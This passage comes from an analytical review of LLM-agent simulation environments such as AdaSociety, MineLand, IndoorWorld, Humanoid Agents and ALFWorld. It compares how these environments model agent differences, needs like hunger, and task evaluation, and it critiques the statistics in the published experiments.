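A carpenter who has no capacity for coal is limited in much the same way as an IndoorWorld janitor who lacks the repair skill. If the missing skill makes agents heterogeneous, the missing capacity probably should too.

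The roles also affect results. In the mini-game Contract, agents first choose groups and then gather resources, and each group splits its rewards equally. In the easy version, agents trained with PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning, got stuck making a few hammers and earned about 23% of the best possible reward. Agents that first trained in one large group with shared rewards, and then chose their own groups, earned 91%. GPT-4 with a handwritten controller earned 84%. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-4 quickly formed alliances once it knew the rules and the differences between the roles. This gave it an advantage over the PPO agents, which had to learn by trial and error that a partner of the other kind was useful.

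*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* goes further, with four types of agent. Each agent can store only one resource, which is never the one it produces, so it earns nothing from storing unless a teammate produces that resource. Larger teams are more likely to include the right partner, but a team of *x* agents loses 0.05(*x* − 1) reward per step. A central planner regroups the agents every ten steps to maximize their total reward. The types are random in each episode and hidden from the planner, so it has to infer them from what the agents do.

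That paper shows what the settings allow, but it shares three authors with the AdaSociety paper, so it isn't evidence that outsiders use AdaSociety this way. Among the mini-games, "homogeneous" is correct only for Exploration. A comparison table with one row per environment can't show this difference, so the most accurate entry would be "configurable".

### Differences in social position

Agents in AdaSociety can also differ in their relations to one another, which the four levels leave out. AdaSociety records these relations as a graph. An edge between two agents can mean that they share information, and an edge from an agent to a group can mean that it shares the group's rewards. Edges have a direction, so if a miner connects to a carpenter but the carpenter doesn't connect back, the carpenter learns what the miner sees, but the miner doesn't learn what the carpenter sees.

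Huang and colleagues distinguish five structures: isolated agents, connected agents without groups, separate groups, overlapping groups, and groups whose members get unequal shares. One experiment starts with unequal shares, switches to separate groups at step 30, and switches to overlapping groups at step 60. Each switch changes what the agents gain from helping each other but not their abilities.

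In another mini-game, Negotiation, the agents bargain over these shares themselves. If two agents agree to split their rewards 60 to 40 and then bring in a third agent for half of everything, the first two get 30% and 20%. Carpenters as a group got more than miners under every learning method, which makes sense because miners can't produce the valuable hammers on their own.

Two carpenters with the same limits can therefore have quite different reasons to act. In IndoorWorld's event-preparation task, by contrast, all agents share one objective. With this in mind, the environments that the IndoorWorld appendix leaves out can go on the four levels as follows:

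| Environment | Profile | Action space | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | one agent | one agent | one agent | one agent |
| VirtualHome | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | acquired at most |
| C-WAH | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | acquired |
| TDW-MAT | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | acquired |
| MineLand | configurable | ✗ | ✗ | acquired |
| AdaSociety, Exploration | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | acquired |
| AdaSociety, other mini-games | role only | ✓ | ✓ | acquired; shared along edges |

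### Personality or obedience in MineLand?

Yu and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a profile changes what an agent does. They used Alex, the agent they built for MineLand, and ran it on a version of GPT-4 that can process images, at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. In two of the experiments they varied extraversion and agreeableness, traits in the five-factor model of personality.

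In the first experiment, two agents had to make a series of tools. When both had high extraversion and agreeableness, they cooperated in more than 8 out of 10 runs. Without a personality, they worked separately in all 10.

The second was a treasure hunt in a forest with 48 agents at once. Yu and colleagues counted the agents whose long-term plans showed a tendency to cooperate. All 48 agents with high extraversion and agreeableness had such a plan, compared with 24 of those with low levels. Yu and colleagues describe these 24 as "only a small portion" of the low group, but if that group also had 48 members, they were half of it.

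The third experiment tested conformity. Several agents stood in front of two towers and had to choose the taller one. All but the last deliberately chose the shorter tower. The last agent had a personality that tended either to conform or to judge independently. The conformist chose correctly when it was alone and wrongly when it followed one, four or nine others. The independent agent was right every time.

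These results could mean that the agents have different personalities or that the model follows instructions. The tower experiment is the weakest evidence for personality, because the prompt practically tells the agent to conform, which is the behaviour the experiment measures. The result is also suspiciously consistent. The conformist agent gave in to a single companion every time, whereas many people in Solomon Asch's similar experiments of the 1950s went along with a wrong majority only some of the time.

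The tool-making experiment is better, since "extraverted and agreeable" doesn't literally mean "share the work". Every agent also gets a request in the standard planning prompt to talk to its friends, share resources and work together on tasks of this type. The agents without a personality apparently ignored this request, so the trait words had an effect that the direct request didn't. But the same prompt requires the model to take the personality into account whenever that field isn't empty. Ten runs with the same prompt at temperature 0 are also less informative than a study of ten pairs of people, because the runs differ mostly in what happens in Minecraft.

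The treasure hunt has two further problems. Yu and colleagues counted plans to cooperate rather than actual cooperation. The task information also included the sentence "Minimize interactions with other players", which could by itself explain why some agents preferred to search alone.

The experiments show that a few words in the prompt can change how MineLand's agents behave toward each other. This may be enough for many simulations. But calling it personality would require consistent behaviour in situations that the prompt doesn't anticipate, which none of the three experiments tested. For example, an agreeable agent might share its bread when it has little left, and still do so the next day with an agent that had refused to help it.

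### Measuring differences in behaviour

Another approach is to measure how differently the agents act, ignoring their profiles and skills. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) does this for agents controlled by neural networks. It computes a behavioural distance between every pair of agents, puts the distances in a matrix, and reduces the matrix to a single value for the whole group.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose three office workers are each in a room with a dirty cup, a broken computer and a colleague. Over many trials, they choose their next action with these probabilities:

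| Agent | Clean the cup | Repair the computer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Janitor 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| IT administrator | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

One simple distance between agents *i* and *j* is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ½ Σₐ |*p*ᵢ(*a*) − *p*ⱼ(*a*)|.

The distance between two agents is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. The two janitors are ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1 apart. The first janitor and the administrator are ½(0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.8 apart, and the second janitor and the administrator are also 0.8 apart. The average of the three distances is about 0.57.

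Three agents that were all 0.57 apart would get the same score as these two nearly identical agents and one specialist. *System Neural Diversity* acknowledges that reducing behaviour to one number inevitably loses much information. The distances between agents are therefore worth reporting along with the average.

Agents should also be compared in the same situation, because even identical agents will do different things in different rooms. The average distance between two agents depends on which situations are included. In the tower experiment, the distance between the conformist and the independent agent is 0 when they are alone and 1 in each of the three larger groups, so the average is 0.75. Adding more trials without companions would lower this average, although the agents would be the same.

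Results from IndoorWorld show why such a measure is useful. Wu and colleagues put groups of thirsty agents in an office with water dispensers and coffee machines. Within each run, all agents had the same preference: water, coffee or none. Adding up the runs gives 28 agents for each preference:

| Preference in the profile | Drank water | Drank coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 28 | 0 |
| Coffee | 1 | 27 |
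| None | 28 | 0 |

The distance between the agents that prefer coffee and those without a preference is 27/28, or about 0.96. The distance is 0 between the agents that prefer water and those without a preference, because the model already chose water by default. The profiles differ in both comparisons, so both would get the same tick for "profile". The numbers are rough, since agents in the same run can influence each other.

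Agents without preferences also behaved less like a crowd of people than one might hope. All eight agents in the largest group went for water, even when there was only one dispenser and a coffee machine was available. Leaving the profile blank produces several copies of the model's default rather than a mixture of typical people.

### What the architects were asked

Wu and colleagues support their four levels with a survey of 20 practising architects recruited through a paid online panel. For each level, the architects compared a design option with identical occupants to one whose occupants differed from one another, and chose which looked more realistic. Between 55% and 70% chose the option with differing occupants, depending on the level, and Wu and colleagues call these scores "consistently high".

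With 20 respondents, 55% is 11 people and 70% is 14. If the architects had to pick one of the two options and did so by coin toss, at least 11 would have picked the different occupants about 41% of the time, and at least 14 about 6% of the time. The lowest result is close to chance, and even the highest is borderline. The paper doesn't mention whether the architects could answer that both options looked equally realistic. If they could, the figures might be more convincing, because 11 votes to 2 with 7 undecided is a much clearer result than 11 to 9. The same 20 people judged all four levels, so the four results aren't independent.

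All 20 architects said that they consider differences in profile in their own work, and 18 consider differences in what people can do, so it is surprising that no more than 14 found the different occupants more realistic at any level. Perhaps the options were hard to judge, or some architects thought that such differences matter in a building but not in a picture of one. Fewer architects consider capability (12) or knowledge (13) in their work. Most of those who leave knowledge out consider it unimportant. It may matter more to someone who studies cooperation than to someone who lays out rooms.

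The survey measures whether architects like the idea of different occupants, not whether IndoorWorld's agents behave more realistically because they differ. To test that, Wu and colleagues would have to run the same office with identical agents and with different ones, and they report no such comparison. The runs with thirsty agents come closest, but none of them mixes agents that prefer water with agents that prefer coffee. The ablations in the event-preparation task remove parts of the scaffold but leave the roles unchanged.

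The missing experiment would be easy to set up. In one version, all six agents would be identical, with the same strength, every skill and the booking password. A second version would keep the personas but remove the other differences. The identical agents would probably complete more of the task, because nobody would have to wait for the administrator or ask for the password. A higher score would then mean that the task was easier, not that the agents were more realistic. To judge realism, a researcher would have to measure who does which job and how often the agents ask each other for help, and compare the results with records from a real office.

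## Do the agents have needs and a daily life?

Two agents with the same profile and skills can act differently when one has just eaten and the other has skipped breakfast, but only if a variable tracks hunger. Without one, an agent eats lunch because it is on the schedule, and missing it doesn't affect what the agent does that afternoon.

### Schedules and meters

Smallville's agents follow schedules. According to Wang and colleagues, who use the same method in Humanoid Agents, the language model plans an agent's whole day from the agent's description, its personality traits and an example of a typical day. The model then splits the plan into one-hour blocks, and those into 15-minute blocks. An agent can change its plan when it notices something, such as a burning stove, but it doesn't get hungrier between breakfast and lunch. Yu and colleagues criticize earlier simulators because their agents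 cook at the scheduled time rather than when they are hungry. However, published tables disagree on whether Smallville has needs.

A need, by contrast, changes from step to step. If *n*ₜ is an agent's fullness at step *t*, then

*n*ₜ₊₁ = *n*ₜ + *r* if the agent eats, and *n*ₜ₊₁ = *n*ₜ − *d* if it does anything else.

When fullness drops to a threshold θ, the agent looks for food. Suppose an office worker has five hours of computer repairs to do, starting at 9:00. Fullness falls by 1 per hour, a one-hour meal adds 5, and the threshold is 3 (all invented numbers):

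| Time | After breakfast | Without breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | fullness 6, repairs | fullness 4, repairs |
| 10:00 | 5, repairs | 3, eats |
| 11:00 | 4, repairs | 8, repairs |
| 12:00 | 3, eats | 7, repairs |
| 13:00 | 8, repairs | 6, repairs |
| 14:00 | 7, repairs | 5, repairs |
| 15:00 | 6, finished | 4, finished |

The worker without breakfast eats two hours earlier, whereas an agent with a fixed lunch break would eat at noon with or without breakfast. The settings also matter a lot. With a threshold of 1, the worker who had breakfast would finish all the repairs by 14:00 without a break, which would look like dedication to the job even though only the threshold had changed.

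In this example, a rule forces the agent to eat. With most language-model agents, the scaffold only describes the need in the prompt, and the model decides what to do about it.

### Five needs in Humanoid Agents

Agents in Humanoid Agents have five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy), each scored from 0 to 10. Energy starts at 10 and the others at 5. When a need is at 3 or below, the scaffold describes it in words. For fullness, these range from "slightly hungry" at 3 to "extremely hungry" at 0. The model receives this description with the rest of the day's plan and either keeps the plan or changes it. An agent that is very hungry three hours before its next meal might have a snack and carry on with its work.

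After each activity, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each need, such as whether the activity involved eating food. A yes adds 1 to that need's meter. Otherwise, the meter has a fixed chance of dropping by 1. On average, every five hours, fullness and health fall by 1, social contact and fun by 4, and energy by 5. At these rates, an agent becomes slightly lonely after about two and a half hours without company, but slightly hungry only after about ten hours without food. Wang and colleagues based the rates on how quickly the agents satisfy each need, not on human biology, so that the needs would influence behaviour enough.

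The yes-or-no questions are a weak point. Three volunteers answered them for 144 activities, and Wang and colleagues compared the majority answers with the model's. The F1 score, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.97 for fullness but only 0.69 for health and 0.66 for fun. The model marked 34% of the activities as improving the agent's own health, while the volunteers marked 4.9%. For example, the model marked giving medicine to customers as good for the health of an agent who runs a pharmacy.

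Wang and colleagues tested whether needs change behaviour by starting eight characters with one need at zero and measuring how long they spent satisfying it over one simulated day. Compared with a normal day, this time rose by an average of 156% for health, 56% for energy, 35% for fullness and 12% for social contact, but fell by 9% for fun.

The health result is the most convincing, since all eight characters spent at least 53% more time on their health. The fullness result is less clear, because Rachel, a character from the television series *Friends*, spent 45% less time eating when she started the day extremely hungry, and two characters from *The Big Bang Theory* didn't change at all. One day per character is too little to tell an effect from chance. Wang and colleagues say the changes for fun and social contact were small because agents already spend 11 of 18 hours on things they enjoy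 and 8.75 hours with others. But if the same model classified these activities, the hours are probably too high, because it also counted ordinary work as fun.

Emotions were even more short-lived than needs. An agent that woke up sad could be neutral again after washing, so Wang and colleagues had to hold the emotion constant all day to measure its effect. Each agent also makes its daily plan independently, so plans can conflict. One agent may plan to watch a film with another at 8 p.m. while the other plans to phone friends.

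*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) later used the same five needs on a scale from 0 to 1, with corresponding starting values.

### Eleven desires in D2A

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces D2A, the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent. Its main setting is a four-room house, where a character called Alice has 11 desires. Six are physical (hunger, thirst, sleepiness, cleanliness, comfort and health), and the others are safety, social connectivity, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction.

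Each desire has a current value and an expected value between 0 and 10. The expected value depends on Alice's character. For social connectivity, it is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if she is slightly sociable. At every step, each current value may drop by 1, with a probability that also depends on her character. The scaffold turns the values into sentences. The model proposes three activities, predicts how Alice would feel after each, and picks the best. It then updates the desires according to what happened.

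Wang, Chen and colleagues measured dissatisfaction, which is the relative gap between the current and expected values, and human-likeness, as judged by GPT-4o. A language model first rewrote each agent's activities in a uniform style. GPT-4o then made 100 comparisons for every pair of agents, each time reading one sequence from each agent and choosing the more human-like one. D2A won most of its comparisons with each of three existing agents, ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob.

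The ranking is useful, but it reflects GPT-4o's judgments of what is human-like, and the check against human judges covered only 19 pairs. The comparison also favored D2A, because the three other agents received a goal and a profile or list of habits but no information about how hungry or tired Alice was. D2A may have won because of its desires and its method of choosing among activities, or because it had more information. Giving ReAct the same sentences about Alice's desires would help separate these explanations.

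### Bread and a zombie in MineLand

In MineLand, agents' needs are part of the game. Each agent has a health value from 0 to 20, a food level and, under water, a supply of oxygen. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of these needs with an ablation in which an agent started with a health of 1, a food level of 0 and two loaves of bread, and had to survive for one day.

With needs switched on, the agent noted that its health and food were critical and ate both loaves, which raised its food level to 10. It then collected 20 blocks of dirt, built a shelter and survived. With needs switched off, it noted that it had bread and no immediate threats. It cut down trees, made a crafting table and kept gathering materials without eating, and at night a zombie killed it.

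Yu and colleagues' result rests on two documented runs, one for each condition. They say that agents with needs also lived longer in repeated experiments on a building task, but they don't report how many experiments they ran or how much longer the agents lived.

It is also unclear why the first agent survived. Under Minecraft's standard rules, health recovers only when the food level is at least 18 out of 20, so two loaves probably didn't heal the agent. The shelter is the more likely explanation. The other agent's plans mention neither its food level nor its low health, so it may not have known how vulnerable it was. If so, a warning about health alone might have made it build a shelter. A third condition, in which the agent sees its health but has no food level, would test this.

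Hunger in MineLand may also depend on the difficulty setting, which is "peaceful" by default and "normal" only for combat tasks. In the standard game, peaceful difficulty removes hostile monsters and stops the food level from falling. Unless Yu and colleagues changed these rules, agents don't get hungry by default in the roughly 3,800 tasks outside combat. The survival experiment must have used a higher difficulty, since a zombie killed one of the agents, but the paper doesn't specify which.

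### Does AdaSociety have needs?

The IndoorWorld table lists AdaSociety as having human needs, but the description by Huang and colleagues doesn't support this. The world state includes resources, inventories and social connections, but not hunger, health or energy. An agent that does nothing misses out on rewards but doesn't get any worse off physically.

None of AdaSociety's 15 resources is food. The tick may be there because Wu and colleagues describe AdaSociety and MineLand together as wilderness-survival environments with tools and food. The agents' preferences don't work like needs either, because a miner doesn't value hammers more after a long time without one. AdaSociety is customizable, so a researcher could presumably add a hunger meter, but it would be a new feature.

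### Thirst and office layouts in IndoorWorld

IndoorWorld's agents have meters for fullness, hydration, energy and social fulfilment. In the sample configuration file, all four start at 100. The meters gradually decline, and agents restore them by eating, drinking, resting or talking to others. Wu and colleagues don't give the rates of decline or a threshold, so readers can't calculate when an agent should get hungry, although they can for Humanoid Agents.

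They used the meters in two experiments. One was the drinks experiment from the previous section, with two, four or eight thirsty agents and either one water dispenser and one coffee machine or two of each. The table shows how long it took until everyone had drunk something, in simulated time:

| Thirsty agents | One of each machine | Two of each machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 (5 without a preference) |
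| 8 | 10 (12 without a preference) | 7 |

Most of these times equal *a*/*m* + 2, the total when *a* agents queue at *m* machines, each drink takes one unit of time, and everything else takes two. The formula is exact for 13 of the 18 runs and off by one or two units for the others. The experiment therefore shows that IndoorWorld handles queues sensibly. It is a weaker test of needs, because all the agents started thirsty and only had to drink once.

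The model's default choice of water also slowed the agents down. Eight agents without a preference needed 12 units of time at one dispenser. The formula predicts that they would have finished in about 6 if half of them had chosen coffee. Wu and colleagues suggest that the default reflects the model's prior knowledge. An architect who relied on this simulation might install too many water dispensers, because real office workers may not share GPT-4o's default.

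The other experiment compared two office layouts with the same 11 areas in different positions. Five agents spent an eight-hour working day in each layout. Only the cafeteria had unlimited food, and eating there took longer than in the pantry.

In the second layout, the agents walked more, worked less and spent more time in the pantry, where they mostly talked. They were also hungry and tired for longer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to longer distances and to the pantry's few supplies, which soon ran out. This is plausible, but hungry people would probably leave an empty pantry and go to the cafeteria. Conversation seems to have influenced the agents more than hunger did.

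The difference may also be partly due to chance. Wu and colleagues ran each task-solving experiment three times but report no repeated runs for the layouts. In the task-solving runs, they noticed that results often varied because agents got caught up in long conversations. Long conversations also set the second layout apart, so each layout would need a few more runs before the difference could be attributed to the floor plan.

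### Which environments simulate a life?

The nine environments can now be compared on both points:

| Environment | Daily life | Needs that fall and recover |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, C-WAH, TDW-MAT | none, only assigned tasks | none |
| VirtualHome | single activities, such as watching television | none |
| MineLand | possible in open-ended tasks | health, food, oxygen; food depends on the difficulty |
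| AdaSociety | none, agents collect resources for rewards | none |
| Smallville | two days, planned in advance | none |
| Humanoid Agents | two weekdays, with plans that needs can change | fullness, fun, health, social contact, energy |
| IndoorWorld | an eight-hour working day | fullness, hydration, energy, social fulfilment |

The IndoorWorld table also gives VirtualHome and AdaSociety a tick for life simulation. VirtualHome's characters act out everyday activities, but a program for an activity such as watching television doesn't cover a whole day. AdaSociety has no daily routine. IndoorWorld itself is a borderline case if life simulation means a full day or longer, since its agents never go home or sleep.

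Newer simulations cover longer periods. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (Chu, Terhorst and colleagues, 2025) simulates a town of 11 people for a week. Each agent has groceries, energy and money. Every meal at home uses up groceries, and the agent goes shopping when its supply falls below a threshold. A restaurant meal restores energy but costs money. When the fried chicken shop cut its prices by 20%, its daily revenue rose from about $101 to $152, while the local diner lost customers.

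These needs limit agents more than the needs in Humanoid Agents do, because an agent without money can't eat out. But Chu and colleagues also require every agent to plan breakfast, lunch and dinner, so agents eat partly because meals are scheduled. They don't compare the town with a version without needs, and sales could have risen there too, since language models learn from their training text that people like discounts.

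*E2SIM* (2026) goes further and simulates 60 days. Its agents keep stable characteristics, while their goals, plans and knowledge change as they interact with a shared world. Over that long a period, an agent can easily repeat the same day. In a single run, *E2SIM* produced fewer near-identical actions than four simpler prompting methods, and an automatic evaluator found more meaningful storylines in its output. *E2SIM* examines random selection, outside events and new goals, so a varied life may depend on more than needs. An agent motivated only by need meters might well eat, work and sleep in the same order every day.

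Simulating needs also leaves out some ordinary behaviour, such as pacing around a room or picking up a pen for no particular reason. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that existing agents mostly act on explicit plans, desires or events, so nearly everything they do has a goal.

### Is a need just an instruction?

Language models are trained on many stories in which hungry people eat. If the prompt describes John as very hungry and the model has him make a sandwich, the need has arguably worked like an instruction to eat. D2A makes the instruction almost explicit by prompting the model for activities that may better satisfy Alice's desires. A low dissatisfaction score therefore at least partly shows that the model followed the prompt.

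One response is to build the needs into the agent's program. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) treats each need as a leaking tank with a current level and a target level, and the agent acts to reduce the difference. But a programmer still decided that an empty tank should make the agent act, so the motive is no more genuine than one written into the prompt.

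A better defence is that a meter, unlike a fixed instruction, reflects what has happened to the agent. A fullness of 2 means that the agent hasn't eaten enough, while "Eat at noon" is the same whatever happened in the morning. Concordia, the software D2A runs on, supports such meters through ordinary code. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) gives the example of a hunger component that checks how many calories an agent has consumed and how recently. The result can then become part of the prompt.

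The defence is weaker if the language model generates the numbers itself. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) has the model estimate an agent's initial hunger and fatigue from its name, age and health, the time of day and the weather. The estimate may be reasonable, but it mostly reflects the model's existing assumptions about people.

The objection is a strong argument against claims that agents have human-like motives. It matters less when the simulation is used to estimate how long the queue at a water dispenser will be, because the queue forms whether the agents are thirsty or following orders.

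Researchers could test the objection with D2A's published code. According to the project's GitHub page (zfw1226, *D2A*), they can mark each desire as visible or hidden, and hidden desires don't appear in the agent's prompt. One group of agents could see their hunger, a second could have the same hunger hidden, and a third could have it hidden but be told to eat regularly. Some agents in each group would start the day with a large breakfast and others with none. If only the agents that see their hunger adjust the time of their next meal, showing them the meter has an effect that the instruction doesn't.

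## How is success judged?

Most of the nine environments score an agent on the state of the world at the end of a run. Others score it on how its actions compare with a script, how much it has collected, or people's opinions. Different rules can give the same run very different scores. For example, an ALFWorld agent that heats a mug and then puts a cold potato on the countertop fails the task of putting a hot potato there, but it gets two thirds of the partial credit.

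### Full and partial success in ALFWorld

An ALFWorld task has *K* goal conditions. Let *g*ₖ be 1 if condition *k* holds in the final state and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores for a task are then

success = *g*₁ · *g*₂ · … · *g*_K and partial credit = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_K) / *K*.

Shridhar and colleagues list three conditions for "put a hot potato on the countertop": some object has been heated, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. This gives the following scores:

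| What the agent did | Success | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| put a cold potato on the countertop | 0 | 1/3 |
| heated the potato and left it in the microwave | 0 | 1/3 |
| heated a mug and put a cold potato on the countertop | 0 | 2/3 |
| put a hot potato on the countertop | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit doesn't measure how close the agent came to finishing. The agent that left the potato in the microwave only had to carry it across the kitchen to finish, but gets half as much credit as the one that heated the wrong object.

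Partial credit can show that an agent did something useful on a task it failed. In familiar rooms of the 3D version, BUTLER completed 19% of the tasks but met 31% of the goal conditions. In new rooms, it completed 10% and met 20%.

There are six types of task:

| Task type | Example | Tasks in seen rooms | Tasks in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a pan on the dining table | 35 | 24 |
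| Examine in light | look at a book under a lamp | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | put a hot potato on the countertop | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | put a cold apple in the microwave | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | put two pencils in a drawer | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 140 | 134 |

"Seen" means the agent trained in the same rooms, but with the objects in different places. Language models that never trained in ALFWorld have no seen rooms in this sense, and papers about them often use only the 134 unseen tasks.

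Papers don't all average over these tasks in the same way. Most divide the number of solved tasks by 134, so each failure lowers the score by 0.75 percentage points. *ECOS* (2026), a paper on training language agents, instead gives each task type equal weight, so a failure lowers the score by 0.98 points in "pick two and place" and 0.54 points in "clean and place".

Neither score covers damage that the goal doesn't mention. An agent could heat the potato correctly and leave the fridge open. *SIMMER* (2026), a planning benchmark, argues that in household environments generally, an agent can have a perfect success rate and still cause problems that only appear after the task is over.

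### Comparing actions with a script

VirtualHome began with household programs written by crowd workers, so Puig and colleagues scored a generated program by its overlap with a human-written one. They computed the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of steps that appears in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. They divided its length by the longer program's length.

Suppose the human program for watching television is to walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit and watch. An agent walks to the sofa, picks up the remote control, switches on the television, sits and watches. Three of the five steps match in order, so the agent scores 0.6, although it completes the task just as successfully.

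Later work on VirtualHome often adds two other measures. Executability is the share of programs that run without breaking a precondition, such as by walking while seated. It doesn't measure usefulness, since a program that only makes the agent sit on the sofa is executable even when the task is to wash the dishes. A final-state check tests whether the required facts hold at the end, as in ALFWorld. *TESS* (2026), a paper on household planning, distinguishes between methods that turn a task's name into steps without any information about the home and methods that use such information. Program overlap can score both kinds, but a final-state check needs a particular home to run the program in.

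MineLand has three types of task, which differ in how success is defined. Yu and colleagues provide 4,499 programmatic tasks, such as harvesting or combat, each with a success criterion that a program can check. The 1,536 creative tasks have a goal, guidance and starting conditions but no success criterion. The 18 hybrid tasks have no single correct result but do have reference material.

In some hybrid tasks, agents build something from a blueprint, and people and a vision-language model (a model that processes images as well as text) rate the building from 1 to 5. In the others, agents perform a short play. Human judges rate the play from 1 to 5, and a program compares the agents' actions *A* with the scripted actions *R*:

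score = |LCS(*A*, *R*)| / |*R*| + |LCS(*A*, *R*)| / |*A*|.

The first fraction measures completeness, or how much of the script the agents performed. The second measures economy, or how much of what they did was in the script. For example, a script might have four actions: kill a pig, pick up the porkchop, cook it and eat it. One agent kills the pig, jumps, picks up the porkchop, turns around, eats it raw and jumps again, so three of its six actions match the script. Another agent kills the pig and stops.

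| Performance | Overlap | Completeness | Economy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six actions, without cooking | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1.25 |
| kills the pig and stops | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1.25 |
| the whole script | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2.00 |

The sum is the same for an agent that performs most of the play and one that leaves after the first action. Reporting the two fractions separately would be better. VirtualHome's rule, which divides by the longer sequence, gives the first agent 0.50 and the second 0.25.

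Yu and colleagues call the second fraction "appropriateness" and describe it as a measure of how coherent and natural the performance is. The formula can't measure that because it penalizes every unscripted action equally. An actor who looks sadly at the pig lowers the score as much as one who walks into a wall, and only the human ratings can reflect the difference.

### Steps, deliveries and rewards

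C-WAH scores a pair of agents by the number of steps they take to finish all their chores, so a pair that completes only nine tenths of them gets no credit for those. TDW-MAT scores the fraction of objects delivered within the time limit. A pair that delivers seven out of ten scores 0.7, and a pair that delivers all ten gets the same score whether it finishes early or just in time.

An average over C-WAH's ten test episodes can hide a failure. Suppose a pair of agents needs 60 steps in each of nine episodes and fails the tenth. If the failure counts as the full 250 steps, the pair averages 79, the same as a pair that finishes every episode in 79 steps. Results should therefore include the number of unfinished episodes as well as the average.

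Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much a partner helps. If one agent needs 100 steps and two agents need 60, the improvement is (100 − 60)/100 = 40%. Two agents that divided the work perfectly and never got in each other's way would reach about 50%.

AdaSociety's main score is the reward agents earn from the resources they hold, often given as a share of what an optimal player would earn. A separate completion score measures how far agents have progressed through the crafting tree. An agent that gathers a hundred pieces of wood but crafts nothing earns a reward without progressing through the tree. Reward is better suited to studies of trade or bargaining, and completion to studies of exploration.

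### Human judges in Smallville

Smallville's 25 agents have no assigned tasks, so Park and colleagues interviewed them about their knowledge of themselves, memories, plans, reactions to events and broader conclusions. Each of 100 human evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full scaffold, three from versions with parts removed, and one from a crowd worker writing in the agent's role. The full scaffold's answers ranked first, the crowd worker's fourth and the most reduced version's last.

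This is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning each make the answers more believable. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the evaluators ranked the agents' interview answers, not their actions in town. All versions also answered questions about the same history, which the full scaffold had produced, although a version without planning might have behaved quite differently.

A ranking also has no fixed scale, so the best of five sets of answers could still be unconvincing, and the ranks can't be compared with those from another town with other competitors. Beating the crowd worker doesn't mean that the agents are more believable than people in general, because the crowd worker was only pretending to be someone else, such as a pharmacist.

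Park and colleagues also counted how many agents in the town heard about a Valentine's Day party and how many came. One agent knew about the party at the start, and 13 of the 25 knew after two days. The researchers looked for the conversation in which each agent had heard the news, to rule out agents that merely claimed to know. Of the 12 agents invited, five came. Three of the others said they were busy, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to go.

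Such counts are more objective than rankings, but it is unclear what number would be good. Full attendance would have been suspicious, since real people have other plans. Four agents wanted to come but forgot, which may be a failure of the planner or fairly realistic behavior, since real guests also forget.

Wu and colleagues give Smallville a cross in their task-evaluation column. This is fair if the column requires an assigned task and a scoring rule, because nobody told the agents to achieve a certain attendance at the party. But the cross doesn't mean that Smallville has no evaluation, and a researcher could easily turn the party into a task by scoring the share of invited agents that attend, which was 5 of 12 (42%). MineLand's tick is generous, because about a quarter of its tasks have no success criterion.

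### Preparing an event in IndoorWorld

In IndoorWorld's event-preparation task, the six agents have one hour of simulated time to complete five parts. All agents receive the whole list at the start and have to decide among themselves who does what.

Wu and colleagues report both the percentage of objects in the desired state (the object level) and the percentage of individual variables with the desired value (the attribute level). If a plate has to be clean, in the event area and on a table, a clean plate on the floor of the event area scores 0 at the object level and 2/3 at the attribute level.

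The table shows the object-level scores with the full scaffold, averaged over three runs. The numbers of objects come from the task descriptions, and the last row is calculated from the five scores above it:

| Part of the task | Objects | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move tables and chairs | 4 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Bring clean plates, knives and forks | 12 | 58.3 | 72.2 | 61.1 |
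| Set up a podium with working equipment | 4 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Book the room | 1 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Prepare coffee, tea and lunch | 8 | 33.3 | 45.8 | 83.3 |
| Published average | 29 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 79.3 |
| Average with equal weight for each part | | 65.0 | 58.6 | 88.9 |

The published average counts every object equally, so cutlery and plates make up 41% of the score and the room booking 3%. Gemma 3 scores higher than Llama 3.3 under this rule, but lower if each part counts equally. An event without a room is arguably worse than one without cutlery, so the published weights may not be right.

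The ablations are easier to interpret with both levels side by side. The first number in each cell is the object-level average and the second the attribute-level average:

| Scaffold | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.2 / 67.8 | 59.8 / 74.5 | 79.3 / 84.7 |
| Without reminders of the current task | 31.0 / 56.1 | 28.7 / 53.3 | 74.7 / 83.5 |
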